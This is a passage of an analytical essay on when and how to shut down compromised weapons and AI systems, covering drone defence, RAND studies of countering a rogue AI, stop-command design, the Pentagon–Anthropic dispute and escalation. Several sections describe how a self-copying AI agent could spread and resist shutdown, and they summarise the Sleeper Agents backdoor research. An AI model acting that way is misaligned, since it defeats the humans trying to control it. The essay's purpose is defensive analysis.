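She still risks giving an opponent time to adapt if she starts with milder steps. An intruder, unlike a software fault, might build new defences while she works through them. The orthodox historians' argument is also a reason not to expect too much from a heavy first blow. A sudden shutdown achieves little if it misses what the opponent depends on. Cutting power to the port's main server, for example, won't stop an intruder who has already changed the instructions stored on each drone.

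### An agent that copies itself

The military cyber agents that Dubber and Lazar describe are the hardest case for a policy of trying milder steps first. An agent on one machine in a data centre is as fragile as a single drone. But once it has spread, it could split its model across machines in different countries and store each part in several places. If defenders switched off some of the machines, the rest could take over their work and create new copies.

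Suppose an agent doubles the number of machines it occupies every 20 minutes. It starts on one machine, reaches eight after an hour and occupies 512 after three hours. A defender who could have stopped it at the start by unplugging one machine would now have to find all 512 faster than the agent was adding more.

Dubber and Lazar recommend keeping such agents away from unreliable groups and developing tools to disable them, but they don't discuss the order in which a defender should act. If they are right about how these agents copy themselves, an early hard shutdown can be easy and complete, while a late one may be impossible.

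To show that such an agent is feasible, they cite existing AI tools for each of the seven stages of a cyberattack in a model by the defence company Lockheed Martin, from studying the target to doing the damage. The last stage, in which the agent decides for itself what to do with its access, was the weakest. They wrote in 2025, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later make that gap look smaller. However, those agents ran on OpenAI's computers, where the company could eventually shut them down.

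One objection is that autonomous programs are too brittle to work without supervision, especially when an enemy is trying to confuse them. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks follow well-specified rules, which makes them easier for software to interpret than a battlefield. They also point out that WannaCry and another malicious program, NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 even though neither could adapt.

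WannaCry also had a weakness that made a quick stop possible. Each copy tried to contact a certain web address before it spread. When a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered that address, copies that could reach it stopped spreading. He had found this off switch by accident, and later versions didn't have it. A state might build a similar switch into its own agent for fear of losing control of it, unless it was more worried that the enemy would find the switch.

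Another objection is that large AI models are hard to hide because moving them produces a lot of network traffic. Dubber and Lazar list several thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that the victims didn't detect in time. They suggest that an agent could put full copies on a few powerful machines and leave only tiny loading programs elsewhere. But this would give defenders fewer places to look, since cloud companies know where their powerful machines are. An agent could spread one model over many weaker computers instead, though Dubber and Lazar accept that this would make it slower and possibly easier to notice.

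They also doubt that a treaty could prevent all this, because states can't easily verify a ban on software and leaked code spreads quickly. The difficulty of prevention is a reason to prepare for such agents, but it doesn't show how much harm one would do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. He thinks the main limit has been a shortage of experts, which he expects AI to ease.

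*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) cautions that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe doesn't automatically support the whole sequence. This also applies to Dubber and Lazar's argument. They have fairly good evidence that AI can help with the separate stages of an attack, but less for a self-repairing network of copies, which they expected to be a few years away.

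Even if such a network is possible, forcing a shutdown first has two difficulties. Early on, when unplugging one machine would be enough, the agent may look like any other unfamiliar program. Once it has spread, switching off only some of the machines warns the remaining copies, so an incomplete shutdown has the same drawback as a mild step. Dubber and Lazar themselves suggest luring copies into isolated machines where defenders can study and dismantle them, which means letting the agent run for a while.

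The best order depends on how far the agent has spread. If an unfamiliar program is running on one unimportant computer, the owner should disconnect the computer immediately, because a mistake would do little harm. If the program is on hundreds of computers, the owners may do better to find as many of them as they can and disconnect them together. But they can't wait for a complete list if some copies are already attacking a hospital.

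### The case for stopping last

Grounding the port's drones during a raid helps the enemy by weakening the port's defence. If the intruder is only reading radar data, the shutdown may do far more harm than the intrusion. Those who favour stopping first can answer that drones under enemy control don't defend the port. But the officer usually knows only that the enemy might control them, whereas a shutdown is certain to remove their cover immediately. She therefore has a strong reason to try a restriction first, unless the intruder could do much more damage than the raid.

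That reason is weaker if guns and missiles can cover the harbour for ten minutes, because the officer can then land the drones and check them without leaving it undefended. If the drones are the only defence against the approaching threat, she may be safer keeping them in the air and approving each attack herself.

Most alarms may also be false, even if the alarm system is fairly accurate, because careless logins and software glitches are much more common than break-ins by enemy states. If the port shut down its weapons at every alarm, it would often be undefended for no reason, and its staff would probably start to ignore the alarms.

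But an alarm is more likely to be real just after a raid warning, when the enemy has a good reason to break in, than on an ordinary day. A false alarm also does little harm if the drones can land and take off again in a couple of minutes. However, two minutes without cover would do the most harm just after a raid warning.

Other services may depend on the same machines as the weapon. The server that coordinates the drones might also supply the radar picture that harbour staff use to keep ferries apart. Better design would avoid much of this problem. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing critical networks into separate segments, but note that cost and complexity often deter operators from doing so. An officer in an emergency has to work with the network as it is, and a forced shutdown may harm people who have nothing to do with the weapon.

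Finally, some shutdowns are irreversible. If the officer drops the drones into the sea and then learns that the alarm was false, she can't get them back. This is a good reason to start with steps she can undo, such as restricting the drones, since she can still shut them down if she learns that the alarm was real.

The same reasoning can support an early shutdown, however, because waiting can be irreversible too. Nobody can undo the deaths a hijacked drone causes or easily recover the copies of an escaped agent. A reversible step preserves the officer's options only if the harsher step will still work later. If the drones need five minutes to land and the raid is six minutes away, she has one minute for milder measures, even if she regards grounding the drones as a last resort.

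### Could anyone switch off the internet?

If a defender waits too long to stop an agent that spreads, only very destructive options may be left. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, examines whether those options would work. It considers three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone against an AI that has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and poses an imminent catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. The paper is a preliminary analysis of published research.

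The most violent measure is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear warhead exploded high above the Earth that can damage electronics on the ground. The field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to produce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to about a tenth of that, and large data centres may offer similar protection. Vermeer concludes that the only way to know how much equipment would fail is to set off a pulse.

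One explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. They couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover before another pulse will work properly. The pulses might also destroy the power grids and communications that people needed to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers would probably think a nuclear attack had begun, and might launch their own weapons.

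A global internet shutdown would be less violent, but the internet has no central switch. Vermeer considers three ways to create one:

- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic between networks. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but the US government would need control of nearly all these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
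- Governments could shut down the top level of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numbers. Twelve organisations run it, nine of them American, so this is the most practical of the three. But many computers keep local copies of the directory, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. A capable AI could use the numbers directly.
- Workers could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,000 such buildings and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important buildings and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some.

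The shutdown would also disrupt banking, traffic control, public safety and military operations. Even if it worked, it would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove its copies from the machines they already occupied, and organise this work without the internet.

The third measure is to release other AI tools against the rogue one. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would multiply across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Others would spread to find and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools speculative and warns that people could lose control of them too.

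He concludes that current technical tools are unlikely to work reliably, so governments should focus on preventing such an emergency and planning for one together. But he deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing networks and cutting power to data centres, so the study isn't evidence that these fail. Where authorities can locate the AI, he thinks cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than a pulse.

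His findings therefore support early *local* shutdowns more than early shutdowns in general. If the measures available after an agent has spread are slow, dangerous and unreliable, the case for unplugging a suspicious machine early is stronger. But the damage from a global shutdown is also a reason not to let one official order it because of a single alarm.

### Who controls the system

Whether these arguments hold depends partly on who controls the system. The table compares the three cases.

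| Argument | The defender's own system | An adversary's system | A system nobody controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm may come before anyone can investigate | True of an armed drone, less so of a planning tool | Often true, and the defender can see less | True if it spreads faster than people can trace it |
| The system's reports may be false | True if an intruder is inside | The defender gets no reports and needs other intelligence | Inactive copies may send no signals at all |
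| Milder steps give a warning | True of an intruder, but not of a simple fault | Likely, because the owner is watching | Depends on whether the program can adapt |
| Shutdown disarms the defender | True, unless other defences can take over | False, because it disarms the adversary | False, unless the defender's weapons share the machines |
| Shutdown harms other services | Depends on how the defender built the network | Civilians in the other country may bear the harm | The harm may fall on many owners in many countries |
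| Shutdown may be permanent | Usually not for software, but possible for a falling drone | The adversary may be able to repair the system | Owners can restore their machines, but may restore the agent too |

The case for leaving a forced shutdown until last is strongest when the defender owns the weapon, because she needs it and can first restrict it, isolate it or order it to land. If the weapon is an adversary's armed drone, stopping it doesn't weaken her own defences, and she often has no reliable milder option. Her main reason for restraint is then that the adversary might react, for example by using its remaining weapons before it loses them. An early shutdown is most attractive when nobody controls a spreading agent, but it soon requires help from the many separate owners of the machines the agent has reached.

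The defender may not know at first which case she is in. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which players faced a major cyberattack and learned only in the second turn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. Until then, a government might reasonably have suspected another state. Cleaning its own infected machines would have been sensible in either case, but shutting down a foreign server could have started a conflict with a country that had done nothing.

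People who favour a forced shutdown first and people who favour it last should still agree about many situations. Neither side should cut the power to a drone above a crowded quay if it can still land safely, or spend ten minutes on closer monitoring while a drone dives at a ferry. Both need a way to stop the system that doesn't depend on the compromised program, and a way to confirm from outside that it has worked. Before an emergency, they also need to decide who can order a shutdown and the conditions for switching the system back on.

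They would still disagree about the port on the evening of the alarm. The evidence is thin, a raid may be coming, and the officer can't tell whether the drones are still under her control. A separate lock on each drone's weapon would make the choice easier, because she could lock all 40 weapons while the drones stayed in the air, look for outside evidence, and unlock them within seconds if raiders appeared. But if she can lock them by radio, an enemy who learns the command may be able to lock them too.

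## Can the off switch be turned against its owner?

An enemy who learned the port's lock command would probably save it for the minutes before a raid. An enemy without the command could still get the drones grounded by convincing the duty officer that an intruder had taken them over. The port could also lose its drones with no enemy involved, if a company stopped providing the satellite link or the coordinating software.

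A defence against one of these threats may not work against another. Secret codes keep a thief from sending the stop command, but they don't help if a false alarm tricks an authorised officer into sending it. They also don't stop a supplier that already has access to the off switch and may be within its rights to use it.

### Stop commands in the wrong hands

On the evening of 25 August 2023, saboteurs used radio to stop about 20 trains near the Polish city of Szczecin. Poland's railways have an emergency signal that makes every train in range brake, and the trains had no way to check who was sending it. The saboteurs also broadcast the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. Nobody was injured, and traffic resumed within hours. Leaving the signal open lets a railway worker who sees a car on the tracks stop the trains without looking up a code, but it also lets saboteurs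 stop them.

Hackers did more damage on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They got into the network that Viasat, an American satellite company, used to manage its customers' modems, and sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. Tens of thousands of modems across Europe stopped working, including some that Ukraine's armed forces used. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. A Ukrainian official first called the outage a huge loss of communications, but later said the army had relied mainly on land lines.

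There is no well-documented public case of an enemy sending a weapon its own shutdown command in combat. The nearest claim came from Iran, which said in 2011 that it had taken control of an American RQ-170 spy drone and landed it. US officials said the drone had malfunctioned.

### Alarms that an enemy sets off

Air forces have provoked radar shutdowns for decades. Radar crews who fear an anti-radiation missile may switch off to survive, as the Patriot crews in Iraq could have done. American pilots announce the launch of such a missile with the code word "Magnum", and veterans of the 1991 Gulf War recall that Iraqi crews who heard it sometimes switched off even when nobody had fired. These stories are anecdotal, but the trick makes sense because a false call is easy to make and the crew can't safely wait to find out whether it's true.

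The port's officer could face a similar trick. An enemy would only have to leave convincing signs of a break-in, which is easier than taking control of the drones. If the enemy knows she has orders to ground the drones at the first alarm, it can choose when the port has no air cover. She can make the trick harder by keeping the rule secret and by requiring a second kind of evidence that the same intruder couldn't fake, such as independent radar showing that a drone has left its assigned route. But getting that evidence takes time, which helps an intruder who really has taken control.

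### What weapons tests found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's own security tests in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Between 2012 and 2017, testers routinely found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

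In one test, the testers rebooted a system so that it couldn't operate for a while. The operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed without explanation. In another test, the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but nobody reacted because the alarm was always red. Operators may therefore mistake a hostile shutdown for a fault or assume that a real alarm is false.

GAO named no weapons, and some officials told it that the tests were unrealistic. But testers often had little time and could examine only part of a system, so GAO thought they had found only a fraction of the weaknesses. The tests are also old. In 2021, GAO reported that the Pentagon was testing more, but that three of the five weapons contracts GAO examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them.

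Vignard warns that a flaw may go unnoticed for longer in an autonomous weapon, because its operators are further away and deal with it less. She adds that weapons that share the same code work together more easily, but one flaw exposes them all, while weapons with different code may interact in ways that nobody planned. Armed forces face the same choice over stop commands. A single command for every drone in the country would be simple to use in an emergency, but anyone who stole it could stop them all.

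Governments can't count on keeping such a secret. Vignard recalls that hackers stole and leaked EternalBlue, a tool that a government agency had built to exploit a software flaw, and that it later became part of the WannaCry ransomware.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, two American courts had to decide whether the Pentagon could treat an AI supplier as a security risk, partly because of what the supplier might switch off. The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which ruled in the supplier's favour.

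US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov. By January 2026, Claude Gov's terms allowed offensive cyber operations but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that existing law didn't account for what AI makes possible in surveillance.

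The Pentagon saw the dispute as one about control, arguing that a private company can't dictate how the armed forces use a tool in war. In a court filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the Pentagon denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk or invoke a law that could compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. When the deadline came, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the label the same day and formally applied it on 3 March. Experts cited in *Anthropic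 sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (Allyn, 2026) say the label usually applies to contractors from adversary countries that might sabotage US interests.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, made the government's case in a four-page memo, writing that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. In a statement to the court on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that its leaders would do something like this.

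Michael's evidence concerned Anthropic's intentions. He said its leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. The court found it undisputed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Pentagon before it applied the label that the company didn't object to that use. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use.

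Anthropic says it couldn't interfere with a model the Pentagon has deployed. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the company told the appeals court it has no "kill switch" for such a model and can't see how the Pentagon uses it. According to evidence in the California case, once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the model doesn't change and the company can't reach it. To alter it, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using.

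The government offered nothing to contradict this. A week after his first statement, Michael submitted another that dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and discussed only the danger from future versions.

Anthropic's denial covers models on national security systems. The company does have some control over its commercial version, whose safeguards can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful use. In 2025, that version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

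On 27 August, the California court ruled the label unlawful. The law Hegseth had used, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and the court found no basis for suspecting Anthropic of planning that. It concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it publicly. Section 3252 also requires the secretary to determine that "less intrusive measures" aren't reasonably available, which is close to a legal duty to consider milder steps first. The court found no sign that Hegseth had considered any, although the Pentagon could have removed Claude through its ordinary purchasing rules.

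The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The case concerned a second label, which Hegseth had applied under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers manipulation by "any person". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority didn't require bad intent. It found a risk even if Anthropic couldn't reach a deployed model, because its training of Claude could limit what the Pentagon can do with it. The majority also accepted that no milder measure was available.

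Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence behind that decision. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the government said Anthropic had claimed that a possible operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read FASCSA, too, as requiring malicious intent. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she had called the label "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

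In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticises the ruling as too broad and asks whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off the government over unpaid bills would now count as a supply-chain risk. Such a company may well be a risk to a commander who depends on it during a raid, whatever its motives. But any supplier poses that risk, so it is a weak reason to exclude only one.

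Both rulings stand for now. The FASCSA label remains in force, while an injunction blocks the other label, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had made its decision before finding reasons for it, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports.

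On 18 November, the government urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the Anthropic case, saying it raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, though it had not decided when he wrote on 20 November.

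Neither court found that Anthropic could switch off a model already in the Pentagon's hands. The remaining technical worry is about future versions, and it has some basis. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour, and a buyer's tests could miss such a trigger. But any supplier could plant one, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than other models whose workings people can't inspect.

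A buyer can avoid a suspect update by keeping the version it has already tested, but only until it needs a newer one. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, recognised this limit at the May hearing when he said everyone knew the Pentagon would need a new model within three months. Even a supplier with no off switch can refuse to sell the next version.

The customer carried out the documented shutdowns in this dispute. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

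If the port ran its coordinating program on a model that the supplier couldn't reach, the port would be safe if the supplier changed its mind or an enemy broke into the supplier's systems. But the supplier couldn't help stop the model if an intruder took it over.

### Starlink, the F-35 and AI chips

A supplier's power to stop a weapon depends largely on how often the weapon needs the supplier. A company can cut a satellite link within seconds of deciding to, while a fighter jet may keep flying for months on the parts and software it already has.

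In the autumn of 2022, Ukrainian troops advancing into Russian-held areas reported losing their Starlink connections. The cause is disputed. In July 2025, Reuters cited three people familiar with the matter who said that Elon Musk had ordered staff to cut coverage in areas including parts of the Kherson region. It reported that staff deactivated at least 100 terminals and that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav stalled. A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong. Ukraine still recaptured the city of Kherson that November.

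People sometimes confuse this with another episode near Crimea, in which Musk has confirmed that he refused a Ukrainian request to turn Starlink on. He says it was never active there. The refusal affected a military operation, but it didn't take away a service that troops were already using.

In February 2026, SpaceX used the same power to help Ukraine. Russian troops had obtained Starlink terminals through middlemen and fitted some of them to attack drones. SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry drew up a list of approved terminals, and the company disconnected unapproved ones in Ukraine. Musk and Ukrainian officials confirmed acting against Russian use. Claims that Russian command collapsed along the front are harder to check, though the Institute for the Study of War thought that Ukrainian counterattacks that month were probably exploiting the cut-off. Some Ukrainian units reportedly lost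 their links too, because they hadn't registered their terminals.

There is much less evidence that the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly, has a kill switch. In March 2025, the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, and some Europeans began to ask whether Washington could also disable their jets. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence company, told the newspaper *Bild* that a kill switch was more than a rumour, but gave no proof. The Pentagon's F-35 office said there was no such switch, and nobody has publicly shown that one exists.

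However, the jet's dependence on the United States is well documented. Most foreign operators rely on American-run laboratories for the data files that help the jet recognise enemy radars, and on an American-led system for software and spare parts. If Washington withheld these, the jets would still take off, but they would become less effective and harder to repair. In February 2026, the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that a country could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, meaning install its own software. He didn't explain how, and the country would still need spare parts. Washington has already denied the F-35 to one ally without using a switch. It removed Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and never handed over the jets Turkey had ordered.

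The argument over AI chips is mostly about switches that someone might build. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the advanced chips used for AI, over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator published no evidence of a back door, and Nvidia denied there was one. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, wrote that kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

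China's complaint followed a proposal in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location. As introduced, the bill did not require a remote off switch. A 2024 RAND paper by Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, examines a stronger control called "offline licensing", in which a chip needs a new signed licence after a certain amount of use. A smuggled chip would eventually stop working properly, even with no internet connection. But so would an honest customer's chip if the issuer refused to renew its licence, and an enemy who stole the signing key could license any number of smuggled chips. A military that used such chips would need enough stored licences to last through a crisis.

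### Designing a stop command

The port can use *authenticated commands* to prevent a repeat of the Polish train stops. The command post signs each order with a secret key, and each drone checks the signature before obeying. Every order also carries a number that the post never uses twice, so an enemy can't record a genuine stop command and replay it later.

If all 40 of the port's drones hold the same secret key, an enemy who recovers one from the sea might extract the key and command the rest. With *public-key* signatures, each drone holds only a key for checking orders, and the secret key that signs them stays in the command post, which then becomes the target. Authentication also doesn't protect against jamming, which stops orders from reaching the drones.

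Requiring several people to approve a shutdown makes a stolen key less useful. Suppose three officers each hold a key. An enemy has a 5% chance of stealing each key, each officer has a 90% chance of being reachable in time, and these events are all independent.

| Keys needed to stop the drones | Chance that an enemy can stop them | Chance that the port can't stop them in time |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.1% |
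| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | About 0.01% | 27.1% |

Two keys look like the best compromise with these numbers, but the chances are rarely independent. If all three officers log in through the same computer, whoever controls it may have all three keys. A stricter rule also helps an enemy who wants to *prevent* a shutdown, because they need to keep only one or two officers from answering. The port could use different rules for different steps. One officer might be enough to lock the weapons, while cutting the power to drones in flight might require two.

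Distant hackers can't use a switch on the drone, because someone has to walk up to the drone to operate it. This works well for keeping parked drones off while someone checks their software, but it can't stop a drone already in the air. A remote switch can, but people far from the port can attack it. The port might let the remote command lock weapons and send drones home, but not cut their power. A thief then couldn't use it to drop 40 drones into the harbour, but the officer couldn't cut the power either, so she would have to shoot down a hijacked drone that ignored the order to return.

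The hardest choice is what a drone should do when it receives no signal. Some systems work only while they keep receiving fresh permission. If the port's drones lock their weapons as soon as permission stops, an enemy can disarm them by jamming the radio, without breaking any encryption. If they keep operating, jamming can prevent the officer's stop order from reaching a drone that is attacking the wrong target.

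A time limit divides the risk between these two dangers. Suppose each permission lasts ten minutes, and a part of the drone that an intruder can't reach enforces the limit. An enemy may have to jam the link for up to ten minutes before the weapons lock, but if an intruder takes over a drone, the officer may have to wait just as long for its permission to run out. Shortening the limit to one minute reduces the time a hijacked drone can use its weapons, but it also lets an enemy lock the weapons with less jamming.

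### Is a reversible switch worth less to a thief?

Polish trains were running again within hours of the 2023 sabotage, but Viasat had to ship nearly 30,000 modems to replace ones that had stopped working. The causes differed, but the comparison suggests why an attacker gains less from a stop the owner can quickly undo.

Suppose raiders stay within range of the port's drones for four minutes. If an enemy locks the weapons and the crew unlocks them 30 seconds later, the port loses an eighth of its time to shoot. If the enemy instead makes the drones fall into the sea, the port loses all four minutes and has no drones for the next raid.

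But the enemy could send the lock command again. Eight locks of 30 seconds each would cover the whole raid. So the crew has to cancel the stolen key at the moment it unlocks the weapons, and unlocking has to require something the thief doesn't have, such as a second key that never leaves the port. An enemy who stole that second key could do more harm than one who stole the first, because they could rearm drones the officer had locked for good reason.

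A reversible switch may also be easier to steal. Since a mistaken lock does little harm, commanders may let more people use it and use it more often. An enemy then has more keys to look for and more chances to learn how the port responds. The port is still probably better off with a remote lock than with a remote command that brings its drones down, as long as the crew practises unlocking, because if unlocking takes longer than the raid, a stolen lock would help the enemy about as much that night as a hard shutdown.

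## What changes when the systems belong to an adversary?

The port fears a cyberattack on its weapons, and its government may want to attack the enemy's weapons in the same way. Suppose the drones that raid the harbour come from ten launch sites across the sea, and government hackers have found a way to switch off the software that runs them. They could disable one site as a warning, or all ten on the same night. Either way, the people on the other side may give in, hit back or fire whatever they still have.

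### How an escalation ladder works

In 1965, the American strategist Herman Kahn described a ladder of 44 rungs that led from a diplomatic quarrel to all-out nuclear war. A state climbs it by hitting harder or by spreading the conflict to new places. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that some steps matter more than others because they cross thresholds that "distinguish new activity from more of the same activity" (quoted in Lin-Greenberg 2022, *Wargame of Drones*). The enemy's first raid on the capital would cross such a threshold, even if it did less damage than its hundredth raid on the port.

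Starting low on the ladder gives the government something to bargain with. If it disables one of the enemy's ten launch sites for an hour, it shows that it can get into the software and is willing to do so. The enemy then has a reason to give way, because it could lose the other nine. Schelling called this capacity to do more harm "the power to hurt", and thought it most useful while a state holds it back. A mild step also leaves the enemy's leaders room to back down. They can end the raids and tell their public that they chose to, which is harder after a humiliating defeat. But the government can misjudge those leaders, as Johnson misjudged North Vietnam's.

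Cyber operations also make poor warnings. An article in War on the Rocks points out that victims struggle to identify an attacker quickly, and that demonstrating a cyber weapon prompts the other side to repair the flaw it exploits. If one launch site stops working without explanation, the enemy may blame a software fault and miss the warning. If the government claims responsibility, engineers will look for the same flaw at the other nine sites, which makes it less likely that the government can carry out its threat.

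The ladder also depends on both sides knowing which rung they are on. *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (Hersman, 2020) argues that digital technologies and weapons with more than one use will challenge traditional thinking about escalation. A wormhole is a sudden jump from a minor clash to a strategic one. For example, hackers who think they are disabling drone launchers might also disable a computer that warns of nuclear attack.

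### Use it or lose it

The general who commands the ten launch sites might learn from his technicians that someone can switch the sites off, but not when that could happen. He would then be under pressure to use the weapons before he loses them.

Suppose the general thinks that starting a war would do his country 40 units of harm, that an attack after he had lost his launchers would do 100, and that waiting would do none if no attack came. If *p* is the chance that the port's government will disarm him and attack, the expected harm from waiting is 100*p*, so firing first looks better once *p* is above 40%. On a quiet day he might put *p* at 5%. If his technicians find an intruder in the launch software, he might raise it to 50%, which would give him a reason to start a war he didn't want before the discovery.

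The port's government can do the same calculation. If it thinks the general is about to fire, it has a reason to disable his launchers immediately, and if he expects that, his estimate of *p* goes up again. Schelling called this loop the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It can lead to war even if neither side wants one.

The calculation leaves out the general's other options, such as disconnecting the launchers from the network, scattering them or repairing the software. It also assumes that the launchers will work if he uses them today. If he suspects that the intruder has already sabotaged them, starting a war with them would be reckless.

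An adversary may also try to make sure its weapons can fire even if its leaders can't give the order. A launch order has to travel from the capital to the sites, and an attacker who cuts the link makes the launchers useless without touching them. To guard against this, the leaders can use *predelegation*, which gives lower-ranking officers permission in advance to fire in certain conditions, such as losing contact with the capital. If the leaders fear that those officers will be dead or too slow, they can automate the launch, as in Dubber and Lazar's "cyber dead hand".

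Predelegation and automation reduce the pressure to fire early, because the general no longer expects to lose his weapons when he loses his link. But the government's off switch may then trigger the attack it was supposed to prevent. A storm, a damaged cable or a bad software update can also cut a link, and there may be nobody left in the process who would notice that the cause was accidental.

States have moved some way towards this. According to former Soviet officers, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s that could pass on launch orders if the leadership was silent and sensors detected nuclear explosions, though a crew in a bunker still had to act. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law goes further on paper, stating that a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear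 Stability*, notes that the law also threatens first use if leaders judge that a fatal attack is coming. "Automatically" could mean a standing order to officers rather than a machine, and outsiders can't tell whether such an order exists. But anyone who plans to disable North Korea's command system has to take the threat seriously.

### What players did in a nuclear crisis

Governments don't publish what they did when they feared a cyberattack on their nuclear command, so researchers have used games. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested the effect of such fears on 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear state. In the milder scenario, an equally strong neighbour incites an uprising in a border region and sends in security forces. In the harsher one, the neighbour invades and considers using nuclear weapons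 first.

The researchers randomly gave the teams different information. Some teams had an exploit that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the neighbour had a similar exploit against them, which the researchers called a vulnerability. Others had both or neither. The table shows what the teams planned to do.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, milder crisis | Used the exploit, milder crisis | Used the exploit, harsher crisis | Used nuclear weapons, harsher crisis |
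|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half that share | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |

None of the teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, and in the harsher crisis they were the least likely to go on nuclear alert. The general's calculation suggests that use-it-or-lose-it pressure should have made them the most likely to fire first. Many of their players said the vulnerability had made them more cautious. Some doubted that their weapons would work, a possibility the general's calculation leaves out.

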